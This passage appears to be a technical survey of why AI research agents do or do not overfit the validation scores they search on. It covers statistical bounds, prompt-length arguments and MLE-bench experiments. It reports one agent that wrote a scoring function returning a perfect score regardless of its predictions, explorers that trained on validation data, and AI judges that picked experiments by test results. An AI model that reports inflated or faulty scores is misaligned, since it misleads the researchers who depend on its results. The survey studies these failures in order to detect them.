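The first expression is the larger one up to roughly n/m queries. The bound holds even if the attacker can see the test items without their labels. Feldman and colleagues' efficient attack achieves an inflation of order √(k/(m²n)), which is less than the bound allows.

A good model weakens this protection because it rules out most of the labels. The ImageNet attack described earlier therefore guessed only among the model's most likely labels. With two labels per image, the problem effectively has two classes. Feldman and colleagues also tried treating the model's predictions as prior probabilities, which helped only slightly, and attacking only the images on which the model was least confident, which helped modestly. An agent that starts from a strong classifier may therefore get little protection from the nominal number of classes. The theorem also applies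 only to accuracy, so it doesn't cover Karpathy's loop, which minimizes bits per byte.

The third protection is forgetting. If each update shrinks the influence of old answers by a factor λ, as in the model by Zrnic and Hardt, those answers eventually stop affecting the search. Suppose two analysts' memories start one unit apart and have a resolution of a thousandth of a unit. If λ is 0.9 and both analysts receive the same answers, their memories become indistinguishable after 66 updates, and from then on they ask the same queries. Zrnic and Hardt also analyze the opposite case, in which each new answer has less influence than the last. The error grows slowly there too, provided this influence falls by a constant factor each round.

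Research agents don't clearly fit either description. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents started every round in a new session, but they read a file of all their past attempts and scores, and saw the other agents' results on a leaderboard. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested which earlier results guide a language model's next attempt. They gave each model the values of a two-dimensional function at ten random points and asked for five more points. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, not the most recent one, so an old result can keep guiding the search until a better one replaces it.

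### How varied agents' ideas are

Agents tend to converge on a few ideas when they aren't assigned a research direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel on training a strong language model with labels from a weaker one. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families and measured variety as entropy, which is higher when ideas are spread more evenly across the families. Agents without an assigned direction soon concentrated on a few families, such as training the model on its own outputs. When each agent got a different direction, the variety lasted, and scores rose faster and ended higher. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because the pool was heavily skewed toward the same few families.

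Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence. Of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of the methods proposed against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on two of the ten problems, the agents switched to a different main method about halfway through.

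In a separate test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, Chen and colleagues gave five agents either one human idea to share or five different ones. The different ideas raised the initial entropy from 1.5 to 1.9 bits, out of a possible 3. The gain disappeared within about 20 methods, and entropy later fell to about 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally common families. The different ideas did not improve scores either. Assigned directions had worked better for Wen and colleagues, perhaps because those directions were broad, while the human ideas were specific and the agents were free to abandon them. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

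Language models that tune numerical settings show the same pattern. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) ran an agent three times on an image-classification task, and two of the runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings. On a task of predicting income from census data, three parallel agents converged on similar settings despite instructions to explore different strategies. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that learns which regions to sample from, found an equally good combination outside the range the agents explored. This evidence is suggestive at most, because each condition had only three runs.

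Redko and colleagues found that language models searched narrowly even when they knew nothing about the function they were optimizing. With 50 trials per problem, the models covered an average of 20% to 35% of the search space on four sets of problems, except for one model that covered 71% on one set. CMA-ES covered 37% to 71%. Putting the models inside a tree search, which can return to earlier points and branch from them, raised average coverage to between 79% and 96%. How varied an agent's candidates are therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the language model.

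These studies measured the variety of ideas and settings, which is only indirect evidence of how much the candidates' errors differ. Candidates with similar ideas can make different errors, since even identical code with a new random seed usually produces a model that disagrees with the first on some items. Some items are also hard for nearly every model, so candidates with different ideas can make similar errors. Chen and colleagues' candidates probably also shared many errors because all the methods for a given problem started from the same small model and trained it for only about half an hour.

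An agent could easily measure how similar its candidates' errors are by saving which items each candidate gets right, then calculating the error correlation for pairs of candidates. The correlation of about 0.6 for image classifiers is a reasonable first guess for agents' candidates, but it may not carry over to other kinds of model.

### The cost and benefit of variety

Searching only among similar candidates limits the real gains a search can find as well as the gains from luck, because two models that agree on 96% of items can't differ in accuracy by more than four points. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) compared three research agents on eight machine-learning problems in *FML-bench*. The AI Scientist, which pursues many ideas in parallel, scored up to 25 on their measure of variety in code changes, while Claude Code, which they prompted to refine one line of work, scored 12. The AI Scientist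 had the best result on six of the problems, including one tie. Variety was positively correlated with performance on six problems and negatively correlated on the other two.

Some of that advantage could be luck, because Zou and colleagues reported each agent's best test-set result from three rounds of up to 100 steps. Reporting the best result favors agents whose attempts differ more. On one problem, the score was the absolute error of an estimated treatment effect, and one agent reduced it to 0.0000. Even a poor method can produce the right value by chance if an agent makes enough attempts. Luck is much less likely to explain the largest gains, such as the rise from 27% to 78% on a task that required a model to learn new classes without forgetting old ones.

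Variety among candidates can increase both real progress and overfitting. Suppose two searches each score 1,000 candidates with 0.3 points of noise. Candidates in the narrow search have similar quality and highly correlated errors, while those in the varied search differ more in quality and have less correlated errors.

| Search | Error correlation | True spread (points) | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
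|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Varied | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The varied search's winner has a more inflated validation score, but it is also better than the narrow search's winner. A larger generalization gap alone is therefore not enough reason to narrow a search. A larger validation set would reduce the effect of luck on both winners' scores.

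Chen and colleagues increased variety by rejecting any proposal that a language-model judge did not find surprising enough. On sycophancy, this filter raised the best search score from 23% to 34% of the possible improvement, but the winning method did worse than the unfiltered winner in a separate audit of the model's behavior. On power seeking, the search score stayed at 41% and the audit result was much better. Each problem had only one filtered run, and the audit tested different behavior from the benchmarks, so the worse result on sycophancy does not show that the agents overfitted the benchmark items.

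Assigning agents different directions is a fairly safe way to add variety if they work separately. People choose the directions before seeing any scores, so the directions can't adapt to the validation items. Picking the best of nine separate searches adds only log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits to what the winning agent learned from the validation set. If agents share their results, as they did in the study by Wen and colleagues, one agent can build on lucky findings from all nine, and everything the team learned from the validation set counts toward the error bound.

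Evolutionary search is riskier because it uses scores throughout to decide which candidates to keep and modify. Wen and colleagues note that it can preserve variety by giving extra attempts to neglected directions that have scored poorly. Several lines of candidates then adapt to the same validation items. If the search later combines these lines, it can add up their separate lucky gains, much as the majority vote does with random labelings.

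## Why methods with short descriptions overfit less

The earlier bound for adaptive searches depends on how many bits of feedback a search received from the held-out set. Researchers can instead use the number of bits needed to describe the final method. This number may be far smaller, because a search can receive thousands of bits of feedback and still end with a method that fits in one sentence.

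### Counting descriptions instead of scores

Suppose a researcher describes a finished method to a reader who has the training data but has never seen the validation set. The argument then goes like this:

1. Fix the reader before anyone draws the validation set. This includes the reader's knowledge, habits and random seeds.
2. List every possible description of b bits. There are 2^b of them.
3. For each description, the reader would train one particular model. None of these models depends on the validation items.
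4. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each model, and the union bound covers all 2^b at once.
5. The search picks one description from the list. It may use any number of scores to do so, because the bound already covers every entry.

The margin for a model that the reader trains from the method's description can be calculated with the earlier formula for b bits of feedback, where b is now the length of the description in bits. For a search that sees 400 exact scores on 10,000 items, the margin based on feedback was 43 points. If the search's final method takes only 100 bits to describe, the margin for the reader's model is 6.0 points.

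Memorized labels don't get this benefit. A reader who can generate the same 400 random labelings as the majority-vote attacker still needs one bit per labeling to know which ones to reverse, so the description takes 400 bits and the margin is 11.9 points. Describing a perfect labeling of 10,000 unpredictable two-class items takes 10,000 bits, which gives a margin of 59 points.

### A referee who slept through the research

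The bound is useless if a neural network is described by its parameters, because there are millions of them. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) counts only what a referee would need to be told to train an equally good network. The referee starts from new random parameters, so the description doesn't need to include the original network's parameters.

The length of the description depends on what the referee already knows. Arora and Zhang's referee is informed, knowing everything anyone knew when the test set was created, and unbiased, knowing nothing discovered since. For ImageNet, the description can just say "momentum 0.9", because momentum is older than the test set. Batch normalization came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks like ImageNet, so the description has to spell out its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

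Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two ImageNet networks. They counted the English text at either one bit per character or ten bits per word from an 875-word vocabulary. They also counted with and without AlexNet's training procedures, which its developers may have settled before the 2012 data came out. The description of ResNet-152 took 426 to 1,032 bits. For 4.49% of the 50,000 validation images, the network's five best guesses did not include the correct label. The bound puts its population error at no more than 7.39% with the shortest description and 9.49% with the longest. The description of DenseNet-264 took 362 to 980 bits, and the network's measured error was 5.29%, with a bound of 8.08% to 10.35%.

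These limits are tighter than those Hoeffding's inequality would give, because error rates close to zero vary less from sample to sample. They hold no matter how many models the field tried on ImageNet, whereas the worst-case adaptive bound guarantees nothing after that much reuse. But they allow ResNet-152's true error to be about twice its measured error. They also depend on judging correctly what an imaginary referee would understand.

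### Handing a method to a fresh agent

Research agents make it possible to replace the imaginary referee with a real reader, because a new agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's search except what is in its prompt. Bertran and colleagues used this in an experiment in which Claude Opus played every role:

1. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model and requests its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. It never sees the validation examples.
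2. Each new best score becomes a checkpoint.
3. A compressor reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other agents check the draft for gaps and ambiguities in up to four rounds.
4. A reproducer receives this prompt and the training data. It has no access to the validation set or the explorer's code, and its instructions forbid tuning.
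5. The researchers score the reproducer's model on the validation set. It counts as a match unless the explorer's score is more than 5% better in relative terms.

| Task | Measure | Validation items | Checkpoints matched at 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | Accuracy | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | Accuracy | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | Accuracy | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
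| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Accuracy | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Generating images (CIFAR-100) | Squared error | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | Log-loss | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Modeling text (WikiText-103) | Bits per byte | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The reproducers matched 38 of the 41 checkpoints with 32-token prompts, and the same number with 64-token prompts. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short prompts left out too much detail. On all eight tasks, the explorers' scores on the validation set stayed close to their scores on untouched data.

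To test how much the prompts contributed, Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers an empty prompt on six of the tasks. These reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains did depend on the description. But a 5% margin is wide when accuracy is high, since a reproducer that scores 89.5% still matches an explorer that scores 94%. With empty prompts, reproducers averaged 91.1% on sentiment and 79.2% on census income, compared with 94.3% and 81.9% for explorers in the one-bit experiment, which did about as well as those that saw full scores. An empty prompt would therefore probably have passed at every checkpoint on those two tasks, so their eight matches are weak evidence. Reproducers matched 30 of the other 33 checkpoints. The evidence from gene expression is more convincing, because empty prompts reached only 62% there and the one-bit explorer reached 75%.

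The most detailed case is a language model trained on WikiText-103. The explorer's version had 12 layers and about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. The compressor described it in prompts of 4 to 64 tokens, and five reproducers tried each prompt. Performance on untouched data held up with prompts as short as 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, where there was no longer room for the batch size, the width of some layers and a normalization step. Most of the 30 choices must therefore have made little difference, or the reproducers would have made them anyway.

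### What a 32-token prompt guarantees

If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are no more than V^(B+1) possible prompts. The margin for the reproducer's model is then

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 50,000 validation items and δ = 0.05, the margin is √((33 × 11.51 + 3.69)/100,000), or 6.2 points. Two reproduced models would have to differ by more than 12 points for the bound to show which was better. On CIFAR-10's 5,000 validation items, the margin is 19.6 points. Reducing it to half a point would take 7.7 million items. The bound is far too loose to certify the small gains that agents make late in a search.

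The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, because the explorer's model may depend on everything the explorer saw. Suppose the explorer's model scores 94.0% and the reproducer's scores 93.8%. The bound limits how far 93.8% can be from the reproducer's model's true score, but the explorer's score could be inflated by more than the bound allows. A researcher who needs the guarantee can use the reproducer's model instead of the explorer's.

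Much of the looseness comes from treating every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally likely. Researchers can instead assign each possible prompt m a probability P(m) before they see the validation set, and give m that share of the failure probability δ. The term (B + 1) ln V in the margin then becomes ln(1/P(m)). If a language model would predict each of the 32 tokens with an average probability of about one in twenty, the margin falls from 6.2 points to 3.2.

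In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues applied this approach to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with a written prompt for each class. They searched for prompts that lowered the training error and took P(m) from a language model. On ImageNet, they could guarantee an error of at most 32%, within six points of the actual test error. The best earlier guarantee for ImageNet with probabilities also chosen without using the data was an error of at most 93%.

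With little data, the guarantee is very weak. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts to detect hate speech using at most 160 examples per prompt. Their best bound on the error was 47%, when the actual test error was 11%, and they got that bound by telling the language model that supplied the probabilities what the task was. One comparison, on a single dataset, fits the description-length argument. A long prompt chosen for accuracy alone had 8.7% error on the search data and 14.1% on test data, while the prompt "Is this hate speech?", chosen for its bound, had 13.1% and 11.2%.

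Bertran and colleagues suggest using the same method for agents' prompts, but it is still an open question how to assign probabilities to the dense technical shorthand in those prompts.

### Telling the agent only whether it improved

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues limited what the explorer could learn from the validation set. After each query, it received one bit indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which reports a rounded score. Explorers limited in this way did as well as those given full scores, or slightly better, on untouched data from all eight tasks, with three runs per condition. Bertran and colleagues think agents mostly choose between quite different methods, whose effects are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer.

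This experiment gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model. The researchers fixed a limit of T = 50 queries and seven improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the jth improvement depends only on which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining j − 1. The number of possible histories is therefore

N(j) = C(T − 1, j − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the seventh improvement this is about 14 million, or 24 bits. If each of the seven improvements gets an equal share of δ, the margin at the jth is

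√(ln(14·N(j)/δ)/(2n)).

With 5,000 items, the margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. When the metric was accuracy, the researchers replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one that accounts for the smaller variation near 0% and 100%. On the five classification tasks, the 95% intervals then extended 0.6 to 2.5 points either side of the validation score. The score on untouched data differed from the validation score by at most 1.9 points and fell inside the interval on every task.

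The intervals are narrow enough to show that the best models were better than early ones, but not to confirm each step between them. On ImageNet, the final interval extended about two points on either side, so two models' intervals would overlap unless the models were roughly four points apart.

A longer search weakens the guarantee. With limits set to the 700 queries and 20 improvements of Karpathy's search, the Hoeffding margin at the last improvement would be 9.6 points on 5,000 items and 3.0 on 50,000. Richer feedback also weakens the guarantee. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that improves the software around a language model and receives validation losses and written summaries of the outcomes. The same counting argument applies as long as the summaries have a maximum length, but a few sentences can contain hundreds of bits. Allouah and Duchi also showed that reporting only new bests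 protects much less when a benchmark has several criteria.

### When agents train on the validation data

If short descriptions explain why agents don't overfit, gains from fitting the validation items themselves should disappear when a fresh agent reproduces the method from a short prompt. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the explorers that were given the validation data and told to maximize their validation score by any means. On five of the eight tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets. For CIFAR-10, they cut the set from 5,000 images to 200 and added noise to 10% of the labels.

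The explorers soon began training on the validation data, and 38 of the 102 checkpoints overfitted by more than 10% in relative terms. The researchers then gave reproducers 128-token prompts and flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

The test could have failed, but it was easy to pass. The reproducers had no validation data to train on and had instructions to ignore any part of the method that used it. If the explorer overfits by 10%, a reproducer that performs about as well as the explorer on untouched data will fall about 10% short of the explorer's validation score, enough to exceed the 5% threshold.

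The result is much weaker evidence about the gradual adaptation that can happen when an agent sees only scores. An explorer with 94% validation accuracy counted as overfitting only if its accuracy on untouched data was below 85.5%. Sun and colleagues' loop overstated its improvement by 0.43 points on 2,000 items, far too little for this test to detect. A failure to reproduce also doesn't prove overfitting, since some methods need more detail than the prompt can hold.

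### What the reproducing agent already knows

The counting argument requires a reader whose knowledge doesn't depend on the validation items. Claude can't serve as Arora and Zhang's referee on old benchmarks, because it has learned from years of research that used them. For example, one of the prompts for CIFAR-10, a dataset from 2009, includes the word "BatchNorm". Arora and Zhang would count this as about 100 bits, since researchers invented the technique after the dataset was released and may have adopted it because of benchmark scores. Counting tokens therefore understates how much information about an old test set could be in the final model.

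A language model may also have seen the validation items during pretraining. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the prompts became very short. Both observations are evidence against the agents having memorized complete solutions, but they don't rule out a weaker influence, such as a preference for architectures that happen to suit CIFAR-10's test images.

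The small gap between validation and untouched data can't rule out earlier adaptation to the public evaluation data. For most of the tasks, both sets are random splits of those data, so any earlier adaptation, by human researchers or through pretraining, would raise both scores about equally. The gap does measure the overfitting that the explorer added during its search. The synthetic gene-expression data largely avoid the problem because nobody had used them as a benchmark, and reproducers matched all four checkpoints on them. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on data collected after the language model's training ended.

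### Long searches and small late gains

No task in the first experiment had more than eight checkpoints, and the one-bit searches stopped after at most 50 queries. Early in a search, an agent makes large choices, such as the type of network or the optimizer, which are easy to name. Later it adjusts settings it has already chosen, and a good value may take several digits to state.

Suppose a search ends with 20 numerical settings, and the reader knows everything else about the method. Stating each setting to three digits takes about 200 bits in total, which gives a margin of 8.4 points on 10,000 items. Stating each to one digit takes 66 bits and gives a margin of 5.0 points. The extra digits were unnecessary if rounding the settings to one digit doesn't lower performance. If rounding does lower performance on the validation set, the lost gain may be real or may come from adaptation, and the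 description length isn't enough to determine which.

The 5% rule does not settle this, because a reproducer can match a checkpoint while losing the last several improvements. A stricter test would compare reproducers working from the last checkpoint with others working from the one before it, to see whether they reproduce the gain between the two. If that gain is 0.2 points and the seed noise is 0.4 points, reducing the standard error of the measured gain from seeds to 0.1 points would take 32 reproducers for each checkpoint. Bertran and colleagues used five per prompt in the WikiText-103 case. The test would also need fresh items, because a setting that exploits the validation items can be short enough to fit in the prompt.

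## Whether agents overfit the validation score they search on

The most direct way to check an agent's validation gains is to score its candidates on hidden test data at every stage of the search. Researchers can do this on Kaggle-style tasks without showing the agent the test scores.

Most of these studies use MLE-bench, which *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for agents that do machine-learning engineering. The benchmark consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, of which *The FM Agent* (2025) lists 22 as low, 38 as medium and 15 as high complexity. An agent usually has 24 hours and one GPU to build a model and submit predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its test score would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. The agent must choose its final submission using only validation scores.

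### Rising validation scores and flat test scores

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe an agent as a set of operators and a search policy. The operators write and change code, for example by drafting a solution, fixing a bug or combining two solutions. The search policy selects which earlier solution to work on next. A greedy policy always selects the one with the best score, Monte Carlo tree search also returns to less explored solutions, and an evolutionary policy keeps a population of solutions and replaces the weakest. All the agents scored each solution by five-fold cross-validation, which the solution's own code ran.

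Toledo and colleagues ran an existing greedy agent, AIDE, 20 times on each of the 22 low-complexity tasks. They compared its actual medal rate with an apparent rate, calculated as if its validation scores were test scores. Over 24 hours the apparent rate kept rising, while the actual rate leveled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, two agents with better operators improved for longer but eventually declined too. The one using tree search got worse after about 50 hours, and the greedy one peaked at a medal rate of about 53%. Validation results improved throughout, and the researchers concluded that the agents were systematically overfitting.

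### What a better final choice would gain

To measure how much choosing submissions by validation score lowered medal rates, the researchers let the agents search on validation scores as usual but picked each final submission by its test score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points (the paper's summary gives 9 to 13). This gain measures selection error. The candidate with the best validation score was often not the one with the best test score, which can happen even when the search doesn't adapt to validation scores.

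Suppose 100 candidates are fixed in advance, and their true quality has a standard deviation of one point. The validation and test scores each add independent noise with the same standard deviation. The candidate with the best validation score would score about 1.8 points above average on the test set, and the candidate with the best test score would score about 3.5 points above average there. Choosing on the test set therefore seems to gain about 1.8 points. But both candidates would have a true quality about 1.8 points above average, because the two scores are equally noisy. The whole apparent gain is luck on the test set, and it arises even though no candidate depends on an earlier score.

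The 9 to 13 points therefore don't estimate adaptation. They also overstate how much a better selection rule could gain, because no rule can predict which candidates will be lucky on the test set. Submitting the three candidates with the best validation scores and counting the best result improved performance by about 10%. This suggests that ranking by validation score found good candidates but put the top few in the wrong order.

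A third condition used test scores to guide the search as well as to choose the final submission. If feedback let agents adapt strongly to the data they searched on, their test results should have been much better than when test scores were used only for the final choice. Tree search and evolutionary search showed no difference. The two greedy agents did improve, with total gains of 15 and 16.6 points, but the final choice alone accounted for over 60% of those gains. The rest could come from adaptation to the test set or from better guidance during the search.

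### The AIRA2 protocol

A group that includes several of the same researchers later tested whether overfitting had caused the decline. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the scoring instead, because each candidate program made its own validation splits and reported its own result. Their agent, AIRA2, uses evolutionary search with this protocol:

1. Before the search, the researchers randomly split each task's labeled data into a training set (80%), a search set (10%) and a selection set (10%). Every run uses the same split.
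2. The agents see labels only for the training set.
3. When an agent submits a solution, separate software scores it on the search set and returns only the score.
4. These scores determine which solutions the search builds on.
5. After the search ends, the system submits the solution with the best score on the selection set. The search never uses that set.

The final model doesn't train on the 20% of the data that the protocol reserves, so the protocol has a cost.

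The researchers ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on 30 MLE-bench tasks, with eight GPUs and three runs per task. The table shows the average percentile rank with and without the protocol. Percentile rank is roughly the share of human leaderboard entries the agent would beat.

| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
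| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The standard errors of the ranks are about four points. The paper's text reports effects of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours, slightly smaller than those in its table. The averaging method may explain the difference. The published medal rates are consistent with 90 runs with the protocol and 101 without it, so some tasks may have had more runs than others. Averaging over runs would then give a different result from averaging over tasks.

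Performance stalled between 24 and 72 hours without the protocol but kept improving with it. Without the protocol, performance fell by half a point, far too little to count as a decline, and the share of runs with a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. Choosing the final submission on the search set worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched selection set. Choosing it on the test set would have added about four percentile points.

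### Noise or adaptation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the decline in earlier studies. Noise can cause a decline only if some scores are much less reliable than others. If every score is equally noisy and new candidates are as good as old ones, the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate rises or stays level as the search continues.

Their paper describes an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. An agent wrote code that stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. If a search accepts reported scores without checking them, it keeps such a candidate as the best so far, and no later candidate can replace it.

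Even a low rate of scoring faults is enough to make long searches unreliable. If 1% of candidates have a broken scorer that reports a perfect result, about 10% of searches will contain at least one such candidate after ten candidates, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Average test performance can then fall as searches get longer while validation performance rises, even if no agent adapts to the validation items.

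The three-hour results support this explanation, since faulty or incomparable scores can hurt performance from the start. On compute-heavy tasks, AIRA2 can score only 1 to 20 candidates in three hours, which leaves little time to adapt to the validation data. Yet the protocol's advantage was already 16.5 points by then, and it grew by only about three more over the next 69 hours.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the protocol helped, because the protocol made four changes at once: it fixed the split, hid the labels, moved the scoring outside the agent and separated the final choice from the search. Preventing agents from manipulating their own scores may have mattered as much as reducing noise.

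Comparing the search set with the selection set tests more specifically for adaptation. If the search had made its own scores misleading, selecting with an untouched set of the same size should have yielded clearly better submissions. It didn't, so adaptation probably did little harm to the final choice. But both sets are used to choose from the same pool of candidates, so the comparison can't detect harm from any time the search spent on changes that only suit the search set. A rising test rank also doesn't rule out an inflated validation score. In the loop that Sun and colleagues measured, the true improvement was much larger than the inflation, so test performance would still have risen.

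The searches also made fairly few queries. At the same rates, an agent can try 24 to 480 candidates on a heavy task in 72 hours, fewer than Karpathy's agent tried in two days. The result comes from one benchmark with three runs per task, and on Kaggle tasks large changes of method help more than long sequences of tiny edits. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute. Their results are good evidence against the claim that agents already overfit badly within a day or two, but they reveal little about what would happen after many thousands of queries.

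### A later test with other agents

An independent study from EPFL and Apple, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), suggests that adaptation matters even less on these tasks. The researchers ran coding agents based on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench tasks for 24 hours. They measured the selection gap, the difference in percentile rank between the submission with the best test score and the one with the best validation score.

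| How the search continued | Rank of validation choice | Rank of best test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always from the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always from the best-scoring solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balancing high scores and less explored solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

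Independent attempts had the largest gap, although they received no feedback from each other and should have had the smallest if adaptation were the cause. A large selection gap can therefore arise with little or no adaptation. This result doesn't show that feedback protects against overfitting, because independent attempts also differ more from each other, which makes it more likely that one scores well on the test set by luck.

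Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the scores of independent attempts aren't comparable because each attempt designs its own validation split. An agent in one long session tends to reuse the same validation code. This idea fits the results on 14 of the tasks, where the gap was 2.8 points for one session and 4.0 for three separate parallel sessions. The gap grew to 9.7 when the three agents could message each other, mostly because the validation choices got worse, while the best test scores hardly changed.

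The researchers also tried to reduce the gap directly, using independent attempts with a total budget of 12 hours:

| Change | Rank of validation choice | Selection gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 5.4 | 3.7 to 7.4 |
| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 to 7.3 |
| Hidden validation split | 61.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 to 5.9 |
| Shared starting code and validation method | 61.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

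Sharing a validation method reduced the selection gap most, but it didn't improve the chosen submissions. The gap narrowed because the best available submissions fell from the 68th percentile to the 63rd. A small selection gap is therefore not a good goal by itself.

The hidden split, the closest match to the AIRA2 protocol, barely helped. It should also have put all the attempts' scores on a common scale, so its small effect is weak evidence against the explanation Brilliantov and colleagues propose. They present that explanation as an untested hypothesis and say the experiment was too small for strong conclusions.

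The two studies' results may differ because they used validation scores differently. In AIRA2's evolutionary search, a false score affects which solutions become parents, so one error can mislead many later attempts. When attempts are independent, a false score can affect only the final choice. The agents in the later study may also have written more reliable validation code. The 4.5-point gap that remained with a hidden split is close to the four points that remained for AIRA2. Part of each gap is luck on the test set, which no protocol can remove.

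People find it hard to judge which solutions have overfitted without untouched data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reports two studies. In the first, the researchers had only the score that the agents had searched on, and they expected the solution by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not to transfer. In the second, they scored solutions on untouched recordings, and the core of Codex's algorithm transferred best.

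### Smaller validation sets

A smaller validation set makes overfitting easier, but it also reduces the number of evaluations needed to score each candidate. *RoboPhD* (2026) tested this trade-off with GEPA, an evolutionary method for improving prompts and agents, with the total number of evaluations fixed. GEPA could try about 7 candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight paired comparisons.

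The validation scores probably became less accurate. If all the candidates had a true accuracy of 70%, luck would inflate the best score among 7 candidates by 4.4 points on 200 examples, and the best among 13 by 7.6 points on 100. The extra candidates evidently helped more than the lost precision hurt. But a search with only 13 candidates has few opportunities to adapt, so the result may not hold when a search queries the same 100 examples hundreds of times. Bertran and colleagues' experiments came closer to that case, and the gap stayed small when agents saw only scores.

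Some recent agents set aside validation data on their own initiative. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build other agents, and several trained a model and then had to choose which saved version to submit. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tested versions on 56 reserved tasks in six rounds and submitted the one from step 98 instead of the last, from step 111. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used 26 reserved tasks and chose update 60 of 81. Opus 5 submitted its last version, and its result was within noise of the others.

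These choices could not have mattered much. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 6.7 points on 56 tasks and 9.8 on 26, so neither set could reliably tell neighboring versions apart. The agents also queried their reserved tasks too few times to overfit them badly. Such precautions reduce the risk of adapting to a validation set, but scores from a small set remain imprecise.

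### Agents that choose by test performance

All the agents discussed so far searched on validation data and had no access to test scores. Some systems that generate ideas, run experiments and write papers lack this separation. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In each, a language model that can see the test results judges finished experiments and decides which to develop or report.

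To find out whether test results influenced the judge, the researchers invented a task that no language model could have seen in training: classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule. They collected 20 research projects from each system and took five candidate experiments from each project, with the same ranking on training, validation and test performance. They made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score. The judge chose from each version ten times, giving 200 choices per condition for each system.

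| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored test scores would have picked a given candidate at about the same rate in both versions. Both systems changed their choices sharply, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst validation results almost half the time. Choosing by test score makes the winner's test score a biased estimate of its population performance, though it may still be a sensible way to find a good model, since the test set had 10,000 items and the validation set only 5,000.

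In one such choice among five equally good candidates with 80% accuracy on 10,000 items, luck inflates the best score by only about half a point. Both systems also start further experiments from the judge's choice, which is riskier because it turns the test set into a validation set. Small lucky gains can then accumulate over many rounds.

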